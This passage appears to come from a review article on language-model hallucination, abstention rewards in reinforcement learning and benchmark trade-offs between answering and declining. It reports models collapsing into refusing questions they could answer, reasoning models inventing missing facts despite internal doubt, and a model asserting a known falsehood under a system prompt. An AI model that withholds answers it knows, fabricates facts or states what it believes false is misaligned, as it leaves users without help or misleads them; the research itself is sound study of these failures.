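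The researchers then tried to protect factual knowledge by leaving out any weights that were also important for MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed, yet accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. The result counts against a clean division between creative and factual weights, but it provides little evidence about a gate. MMLU measures whether a model picks the right option, and a model can lose knowledge without inventing answers more often. Banerjee and colleagues' layer probes also provide little evidence about a gate, because they predicted unusual solutions rather than false assertions.

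Lindsey and colleagues studied one kind of creative writing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing such features changed how the line was likely to end. They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined. They don't report that the "can't answer" features played any part, but they traced only a fraction of what the model was doing and didn't test whether strengthening those features would disrupt the rhyme.

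The missing experiment looks feasible on Gemma 2 because its weights and Ferrando and colleagues' code are public. Researchers could strengthen the unknown-item feature just enough to stop most false answers, then ask the same model for courtroom scenes about people and companies that don't exist. Readers would judge the scenes blind, and any refusals would count against the altered model. If the scenes were as good as before, that would be direct evidence that the mechanism controlling whether the model answers is separate from the one that generates the content. Worse scenes would be harder to interpret, because strengthening the feature also weakens the model's attention to names, and a story depends on keeping track of its characters.

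## Experiments that train models to know when they are unsure

Strengthening one feature can make a model decline a question, but developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it. Training could stop a model from citing *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries* in a brief, but it might also make the model worse at writing the novelist's courtroom scene. Since 2025, several research teams have tried calibration-aware training, in which the reward depends on abstention or stated confidence as well as correctness. This training has sharply reduced false answers, though some of the models ended up answering no questions.

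### What a correctness reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Most of these experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

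Here r is the answer's reward and A is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour.

Suppose a lawyer asks which court decided a case, and the model responds eight times. Two answers are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". A correctness reward gives 1 to the right answers and 0 to everything else, so the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. If none of the eight had been right, all the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The model therefore learns to guess from questions where guessing sometimes works, and training on the other questions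 doesn't correct the habit.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested four models on three sets of unanswerable questions before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. All four became less likely to decline to answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Developers still have a good reason to use this reward. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with it on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. (The team overlaps with that of the H-neurons study.) Right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, and abstentions fell from 6% to zero. Wrong answers also fell, from 55.3% to 43.7%, because the model got better at recalling what it knew. A correctness reward can thus reduce false answers to questions the model can answer while increasing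 them on unanswerable questions.

### Paying for abstention

One way to change the incentive is to give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is more than 2t − 1 only when p is greater than t. This is the threshold rule again, now as a training reward instead of an instruction in the prompt. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, credit this version to Wu and colleagues. They also point out that the common choice of 0 for an abstention fixes the threshold at one half, however much an error would matter.

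In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option and varying the reward for choosing it. In the table, the threshold follows from that reward, and each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold t | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
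|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen gave up about 17 right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 17 wrong ones. The answers it dropped would have been right about half the time, which is below the 65% threshold, so it abstained roughly where the reward favored abstaining. Granite abstained on every question and so scored 0.3 per question, slightly less than the 0.32 that the more selective Granite from the row above would have scored under the same rule. The test had only about 100 questions, so a gap that small could be chance, but Granite certainly gained nothing by giving up its remaining right answers.

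The same method failed in a different way on maths problems without answer options. Before training, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" on these problems, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the trained model got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning, by replacing a random 30% of the correct answers in a training set with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. Per hundred problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer right answers than the model that never abstained.

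### The collapse into constant abstention

Gao and colleagues call Granite's kind of failure the "abstention trap", and they trace it to how training compares responses within a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If six wrong answers earn −1 and two abstentions earn 0, the abstentions have an advantage of 1.73. They would have the same advantage if they earned −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. Every such group therefore pushes the model towards abstaining, even if abstaining earns only slightly more than a wrong answer. Once a whole group abstains, its rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

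KARL, the team's training method, makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one of the model's answers to a question is right, right answers earn +1 and everything else earns −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. At first, half of the training questions use the plain correctness reward instead, which doesn't favour abstentions over wrong answers and so keeps the model out of the trap. In a second stage, the group-dependent reward applies to every question. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions:

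| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues report that KARL reduced hallucination by 38.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 4.0 points compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model trained with the correctness reward, KARL gave 13.6 points fewer right answers and 27 points fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade-off for most lawyers. On TriviaQA, an easier quiz, KARL gave 3.7 points fewer right answers than even the untrained model.

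Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, is a smaller fix. It leaves the rewards unchanged and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of an abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. This adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt failed to −1 when every attempt succeeded. TIAR beat the fixed +1, 0 and −1 reward scheme on 17 of 31 sets of questions in a single training run, so the evidence that it works better is weak.

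Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue that the trap has a deeper cause than the grouping. In their analysis, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. A model answers with probability σ, which depends on an internal number v through σ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training changes v at the rate

σ(1 − σ) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)]

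The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score for answering. The last is the pull of the KL penalty back towards the model's starting point v₀, with strength β. The factor in front multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.0001 when it answers one question in ten thousand. As the model answers less often, the reward for answering and the pull back to its old behaviour therefore both shrink, and neither can get it answering regularly again for a very long time.

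When answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions lowers v for the easy ones too, because all questions share the model's weights. If each question had its own v, there would be little harm, because the expected score on easy questions would stay positive and the model would keep answering them.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard quiz questions. They tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the smaller model's median probability of answering one of these fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The larger model also stopped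 answering within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

This experiment is the best support here for the worry that suppressing false answers also suppresses good output. The lawyer's penalty for *Marlow* could make a model refuse to name cases it knows, and perhaps refuse the novelist too, if one mechanism governs both kinds of refusal. But the researchers chose the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for a collapse, and they made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. They didn't test refusals in free text or requests for fiction. The control run also shows that learning when to abstain doesn't have to cause the collapse, which depended on how the hard questions entered the reward.

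Their analysis also shows that a high penalty can lose its effect. Suppose a developer sets the penalty at 9 so that the model answers only when it is at least 90% sure. Once the model has become cautious, a group of eight responses may contain seven abstentions and one answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. These values would be the same with a penalty of 1, because the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, which grows in step with the penalty. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, instead of the 90% the developer intended.

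Che and colleagues recommend that during training, models answer every question and report their confidence rather than abstain. Software should apply the confidence threshold afterwards.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to report their confidence. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

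p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The model does best when q = p, because the last term is then zero. An honest answer therefore earns p² on average. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30%, it earns an average of 0.09. If it reports 90% instead, it earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27.

Since p² is above zero whenever the answer has any chance of being right, a doubtful answer is still worth giving. The abstention reward removes such answers. With a threshold of 0.75, abstaining earns 0.5, and the two schemes compare as follows:

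| Chance of being right | Average for answering, abstention scheme | Better choice, abstention scheme | Average for an honest answer, confidence scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | abstain | 0.01 |
| 30% | −0.4 | abstain | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.4 | abstain | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.8 | answer | 0.81 |

This difference matters for speculation. A lawyer may ask how a court would rule on a question that no court has decided, and a suggestion with a 30% chance of being right can be useful if it is labeled that way. A model that knew exactly how uncertain it was would withhold the suggestion under the abstention scheme, but would offer it with 30% confidence under the confidence scheme. Under the confidence scheme, the model might even mention *Marlow*, with a stated confidence near zero, but it would no longer present the case as fact. The confidence scheme can therefore reduce hallucination without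 reducing the number of suggestions the model makes.

The confidence scheme doesn't reward originality, though. If the model reports its confidence honestly, a conventional answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, and an unusual one with a 10% chance earns 0.01. The conventional answer is three times as likely to be right but earns nine times as much, so the model has even less reason than before to try the unusual one. The scheme also needs a correct answer to compare with, which a courtroom scene doesn't have.

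The reward must include a term for correctness. If a model were rewarded only for accurate confidence, it could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the two rewards removes this incentive. Che and colleagues find a remaining weakness. The average reward is 2pq − q², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence. When q is zero, the reward is zero whatever p is, so a model that reports no confidence gains nothing by finding a better answer. They recommend giving correctness more weight. With a weight of 2, a model that reports its confidence honestly (q = p) earns p + p² on average, and improving the answer always increases the reward.

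### How well confidence training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence.

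| Model | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. About 38% of the answers were still wrong, but the model's stated confidence now closely matched how often it was right. On the other tests, the model was better calibrated than the models it was compared with, but its confidence was still unreliable, differing from its accuracy by an average of 21 points. It sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

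The gain came mostly from the reward, not the extra reasoning. When the researchers asked the model with the correctness reward to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A second model, trained only to judge the first one's answers, had an error of 0.07, close to the combined model's 0.03. This suggests that on familiar questions a separate evaluator can achieve most of the improvement without changing the model that generates the answers.

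Training a model to analyse uncertainty can reduce its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. In one variant, Damani and colleagues gave the model 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty before reinforcement learning on maths problems. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% before any training and 50.9% after reinforcement learning alone. The researchers suspect that the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

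Che and colleagues tried their own version of the reward, which gives correctness double weight, on the mixture that had made their other models stop answering. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept answering. The share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They measured confidence with a simple probe of the model's internal activity, so they haven't shown that the model would express the same confidence in words.

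*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one −1, minus half the squared error of the model's confidence. The researchers derive that confidence from the average probability of the answer's tokens. The reward for abstaining depends on the other answers in the group. It is about 0.49 with six wrong answers and no right ones, 0 with three of each, and −0.49 with six right answers and no wrong ones. The training thus discourages a model from abstaining on a question it can usually answer.

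CalibraRL lowered calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions, with Wikipedia documents in the prompt. The answers it gave were also more accurate than those under the fixed +1, 0 and −1 scheme, by about four points for Llama 3 8B and five for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains came partly from answering fewer questions. On Natural Questions, the published scores for Llama work out to 26.5% right and 12.1% wrong with CalibraRL, against 33.7% right and 19.4% wrong with the fixed scheme. CalibraRL therefore gave about seven fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about seven fewer right ones. That may well be an improvement for a lawyer, but it isn't evidence that the model is much better at detecting when it is likely to be wrong.

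### Tests on open-ended writing

These experiments all use questions with a correct answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained and tested models on longer, open-ended responses, which makes their work more relevant to the dispute about creativity. For each response, a program retrieves web pages on the subject, and a second model checks whether they contradict the response. The response scores 1 if the second model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also scores 1, because it contradicts nothing.

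An invention that no web page contradicts also gets a reward of 1. This allows new ideas, but it might also allow *Marlow*, since nobody has written a page saying that the case doesn't exist. In practice, the training reduced unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues compared several rewards using the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same learning algorithm. The hallucination rate is the share of claims in biographies and similar texts that the evidence didn't support. The helpfulness score comes from AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges responses to everyday instructions.

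| Reward | Hallucination rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| General quality, as rated by a model | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims that the evidence supports | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions (all or nothing) | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward removed the most false claims and left helpfulness almost unchanged. The reward for supported claims did worse on both measures because the model learned to pad its responses with irrelevant truths and safe generalities. Here the loss of quality came from a poorly chosen reward, not from the reduction in hallucination. If this result holds for fiction, reducing hallucination does not have to reduce creativity.

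The biography results suggest the same. The model mostly cut false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time when the prompt allowed it. When the prompt asked for a best guess instead, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. The trained model could therefore still guess about as well as before, and it could give or withhold its guesses depending on the instruction. A lawyer and a novelist would need this kind of control if they shared one model.

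Chen and colleagues planned to stop training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the stable scores are partly a product of the design. They also chose training requests that call for checkable facts, which probably excluded most fiction. When they made the KL penalty too weak, the model learned to give very short responses, which rarely contradict anything, and its helpfulness fell.

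Above all, these experiments didn't measure creativity. AlpacaEval rewards relevant and complete responses, and a story can be both without containing any new ideas. The other experiments didn't score stories or ideas either. Gao and colleagues say that their three-way reward suits open-ended text less well, and Zhang and colleagues leave longer responses to future work. The experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that a model can learn to make fewer false claims while remaining about as helpful, knowledgeable and good at maths.

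### Loss of variety from reinforcement learning itself

If someone tested such a model on fiction and found its stories duller, the calibration reward would not necessarily be the cause, because reinforcement learning can reduce variety whatever it rewards. Pan and colleagues note that under GRPO a model tends to converge on a single response to each question.

The question about a planet with rings shows how this can happen. "Saturn" and "Neptune" are both right, so a correctness reward gives 1 to each. But at a temperature of 1 the model answers "Saturn" about seven times as often, so training reinforces it about seven times as often. The wrong answer, "Mars", becomes rarer, but "Neptune" also loses its share of the right answers, even though nothing in this process involves honesty or abstention.

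A KL penalty counteracts the narrowing by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Damani and colleagues didn't use one, so both of their trained models may have lost variety. Because the two differ mainly in whether the reward includes confidence, researchers could test that reward's effect on fiction by comparing the quality and variety of courtroom scenes written by the original model and both trained ones. If both trained models repeated themselves equally, the confidence reward would not be the cause. If only the model trained with the confidence reward repeated itself, that would be the first real evidence from training for the forced trade-off.

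Chen and colleagues compared three rewards using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Only one caused a large drop in helpfulness, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the drop. But a model's helpfulness score can stay high while its responses grow more alike, because a judge who reads one response at a time can't see the repetition.

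## What abstention costs in released models

Developers already release models that abstain on some factual questions, and each abstention may withhold an answer that would have been right. Measuring this tradeoff requires both coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers, and the error rate, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither number means much alone, because a model can get an error rate of zero by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

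### A hundred questions about case law

Suppose a lawyer asks a model 100 questions about precedents. The model is 95% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 60% sure on 30 and 20% sure on 30, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it answers everything, it gets 38 + 18 + 6 = 62 right. It could also answer only when its confidence is above some threshold:

| Policy | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
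|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 62 | 38 | 38% | **62** | 24 | −52 |
| Answer above 50% | 70% | 56 | 14 | 20% | 56 | **42** | 14 |
| Answer above 75% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | **32** |

Answering every question scores highest when errors carry no penalty, but the most cautious policy does when each error loses 3 points. This applies the threshold rule from the discussion of grading to a whole test.

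As a model gets more cautious, it loses more right answers for each error it avoids. Moving from the first policy to the second loses 6 right answers and avoids 24 wrong ones. Moving from the second to the third loses 18 right answers and avoids only 12 wrong ones. If a developer insists on almost no errors, most of the additional answers the model withholds will be right.

The small loss from the first step also depends on the model's ability to identify doubtful answers. If it abstained on 60 questions at random, it would get about 25 right and 15 wrong, compared with 38 right and 2 wrong when it abstains on the 60 most doubtful.

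### What models get right when told to guess

Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones.

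The two models may differ in which facts they can recall, so this comparison can't measure what the newer model lost by abstaining, even though the trade-off looks favorable. The Nature article has better evidence because Kalai and colleagues ran each of several models on SimpleQA twice, once with the plain question and once with an instruction to make a best guess. The figures for the last three models are calculated from their published average scores.

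| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per hundred questions. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give, so it was fairly good at picking which questions to skip. Abstaining was worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini in accuracy once both were guessing, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from its willingness to guess.

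Claude Opus 4.5 lost more right answers by abstaining. It declined a third of the questions. When it guessed instead, it got 9 more of every hundred questions right, so more than a quarter of the answers it withheld would have been right. A user who could easily check the answers might reasonably prefer to see the guesses.

In both cases, the models gave the missing answers when prompted for them. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Abstaining had not removed the model's ability to speculate, at least on short factual questions, but users have to know to ask for a guess.

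### The 2026 results on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors. It gives a model 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention, then scales the total to run from −100 to 100. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the test had 6,000 expert-level questions in fields including law, health, business and software engineering.

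In late 2025, most models tested would have scored higher by answering no questions, which earns a zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. Artificial Analysis later gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 44.

In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't comparable with those. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models used their answers:

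| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | **68** | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | **54** | **45** |

(Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger, so neither is simply more reliable. We can't tell from this comparison how many of Carbon's missing answers would have been right, because nobody has published its score when told to guess.

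Still, errors have fallen from one generation to the next without a drop in right answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the original questions, which works out to wrong answers on about 40% of all questions. Carbon answers 5% wrong on a harder set, and slightly more right than Gemini 3 Pro did on the original. It probably both knows more and abstains more than its predecessor, so the improvement isn't all due to caution.

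Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate in these reports by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, including those it declined. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, although only about 24% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100%, even if it gets few of them wrong.

A low rate can be just as misleading. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Kalai and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a question in Māori. A model with no Māori can abstain, while one with a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the three highest, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

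### What the developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied their release, uses the public questions from AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, though the gap was within the margin of error. (That figure isn't comparable with Fable 5.1's 46, because the questions and safeguards differ.)

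Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. The scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so the models' nearly equal scores suggest that the extra answers were about as likely to be wrong as right. A lawyer would probably prefer a model that abstains more often, as Mythos 5 does, while someone trying to recall the name of a film would probably prefer Mythos 5.1.

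OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated the reported errors less often. But the hallucination results don't include an abstention rate. This is a serious omission, because readers can't tell whether the improvement came from more accurate answers or from declining to answer more often.

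### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

On some questions, a model can abstain without withholding a right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or answers nobody knows. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

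Surprisingly, two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than versions of the same models without reasoning training. They often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed uncertainty in their working. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning problems but generally even less likely to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could detect internally that a problem was unsolvable and still not indicate this in their output.

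Kirichenko and colleagues report that when those models abstained, they were generally right to. The failures the study measured came from false confidence rather than too much caution.

Part of this finding is now out of date. Reasoning is evidently compatible with frequent abstention, since GPT-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads AA-Omniscience at a high reasoning setting. But those benchmarks test facts the model may not have learned. A model that detects those gaps well may still miss that a question omits information it needs, such as the dog's weight. The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, are too old to show how current models handle such questions.

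### Choices between answering and declining

Besides answering confidently or abstaining, a model can ask for missing information or give a partial answer. For the dog, it could ask for the weight, or explain that the owner should multiply the prescribed dose per kilogram by the dog's weight in kilograms. Both responses are more useful than "I don't know", and neither invents anything.

A chatbot with web access can search for facts the model lacks. AA-Omniscience is run without search, so its figures probably overstate how often abstention affects people who use such chatbots. Search doesn't remove the problem, though, since it only halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in *HalluHard*.

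A hedged answer gives the model's best guess and labels it as one. Its value depends on what the reader does next. In the example of 100 questions, suppose errors cost 3 points and the model states its 40 surest answers plainly but marks the other 60 as guesses. The lawyer checks each guess at a cost of 0.1 points, keeps the 24 that are right and throws out the rest. The total is

32 + 24 − 60 × 0.1 = 50

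This is well above the 32 points for abstaining on those questions. In general, a marked guess is worth passing on if the penalty for checking it is smaller than its probability of being right. But if the lawyer ignores the labels and uses every answer, the total is −52, the same as if the model had marked none of its guesses. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

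Hedging also suits legitimate requests to speculate, for example about how a court would rule on an undecided question. A flat refusal there would be accurate but nearly useless. AbstentionBench counts a response with caveats or a partial answer as an abstention, so a model could note that the question is open, argue for the more likely outcome and still pass.

This broad definition makes the benchmark fairer to careful models, but it gives a helpful hedge and a bare "I can't answer" the same mark, so the score doesn't show how much help users lose. AA-Omniscience similarly gives a partial answer zero points, the same as no answer, and neither test measures what readers do with the response.

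User votes give a rough idea of whether people prefer a model that always has an answer. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have got about 37% of the questions wrong and declined very few. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that in the same period, people comparing responses without knowing which model wrote them ranked GPT-5.5 seventh for text, while Claude Opus models led most categories. GPT-5.5's readiness to answer wasn't enough to put it first, but the votes are weak evidence about hedging because people were also judging style and general quality, and may not have noticed which answers were false.

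### Lost helpfulness and lost creativity

If a model declines to name a precedent it could have named, the lawyer loses some help, but the novelist is affected only if the model also refuses to write *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries* or writes a duller courtroom scene. The abstention figures above don't measure these effects on fiction, because they all come from questions of fact or judgment. Gemini 4 Carbon could leave a third of AA-Omniscience unanswered and still write fiction as freely as any other model.

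Caution can spread from one set of questions to another. In the training experiment by Che and colleagues, penalties on hard quiz questions made models stop answering easy ones. The system cards offer only indirect evidence on whether caution also spreads to fiction.

OpenAI reports that Astra, the model that made fewer factual errors, is also less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. So reducing errors didn't require making the model more cautious in general. But the refusal tests cover sensitive topics, where a model may refuse requests because they appear dangerous, which has little to do with whether it can answer correctly.

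In Anthropic's automated audit, other models hold thousands of test conversations with a new model. The audit scores creative work separately from needless refusals, and also rates how fun the model is to talk to. Mythos 5 abstained more than Mythos 5.1, but the audit rated it more fun. This is only slight evidence against the idea that factual caution spreads to a model's other behavior, because many other things changed between the two versions and being fun isn't the same as being creative.

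Another of Anthropic's tests, MASK, suggests a more plausible way that honesty training could make fiction duller. It checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than other recent Claude models. For example, it would argue that the moon landing was a hoax when a system prompt told it to, even though its reasoning described the claim as false and "low-harm". MASK counts this as a failure, but a novelist who wanted a conspiracy theorist's monologue would ask for much the same text. Training that penalised every false sentence written on request would improve the score, but it could also make the model refuse to write the monologue. To avoid this, the training would have to include both kinds of request and penalise false claims only when the reader is supposed to believe them.

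## Studies that score creativity and hallucination in the same text

To find out whether more inventive texts are also less accurate, researchers have to score both properties in the same text. Tests such as AA-Omniscience count false answers but contain no fiction, and Banerjee and colleagues scored stories and programs for creativity without counting their hallucinations. Two studies have come close to scoring both, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions. One treats hallucination as a sign of a valuable talent for storytelling, while the other calls imagination an "antidote" to hallucination.

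### Why separate tests can't settle the question

Many creativity tests give higher scores to answers that are further from the common ones, whether or not the request allows such answers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* that such a test can give the same score to a clever repair made with the tools at hand and to a program that calls a function that doesn't exist. Hallucination tests, by contrast, count anything in a text that the source doesn't support as an error, even if the user asked for invention.

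Suppose a model writes courtroom scenes for a novelist, and researchers score them for both creativity and hallucination. The scene that departs furthest from familiar stories will score highest on creativity, and probably on hallucination too. The two scores would rise together even if the novelist wanted every invention.

*Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) tested several hallucination detectors on stories that a system had written from scientific papers for non-experts. One story compared a program called HERMES to Hermes, the swift messenger of the Greek gods. A detector flagged this apt comparison as a hallucination but missed that the same story wrongly expanded "FM" as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models". GPT-5.1, used as a judge, agreed better with human judgment but still marked harmless background as hallucinated. These are hand-checked examples,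 not measured error rates, but they show that a hallucination score for a creative text can be wrong in both directions.

### Story-like language in false replies
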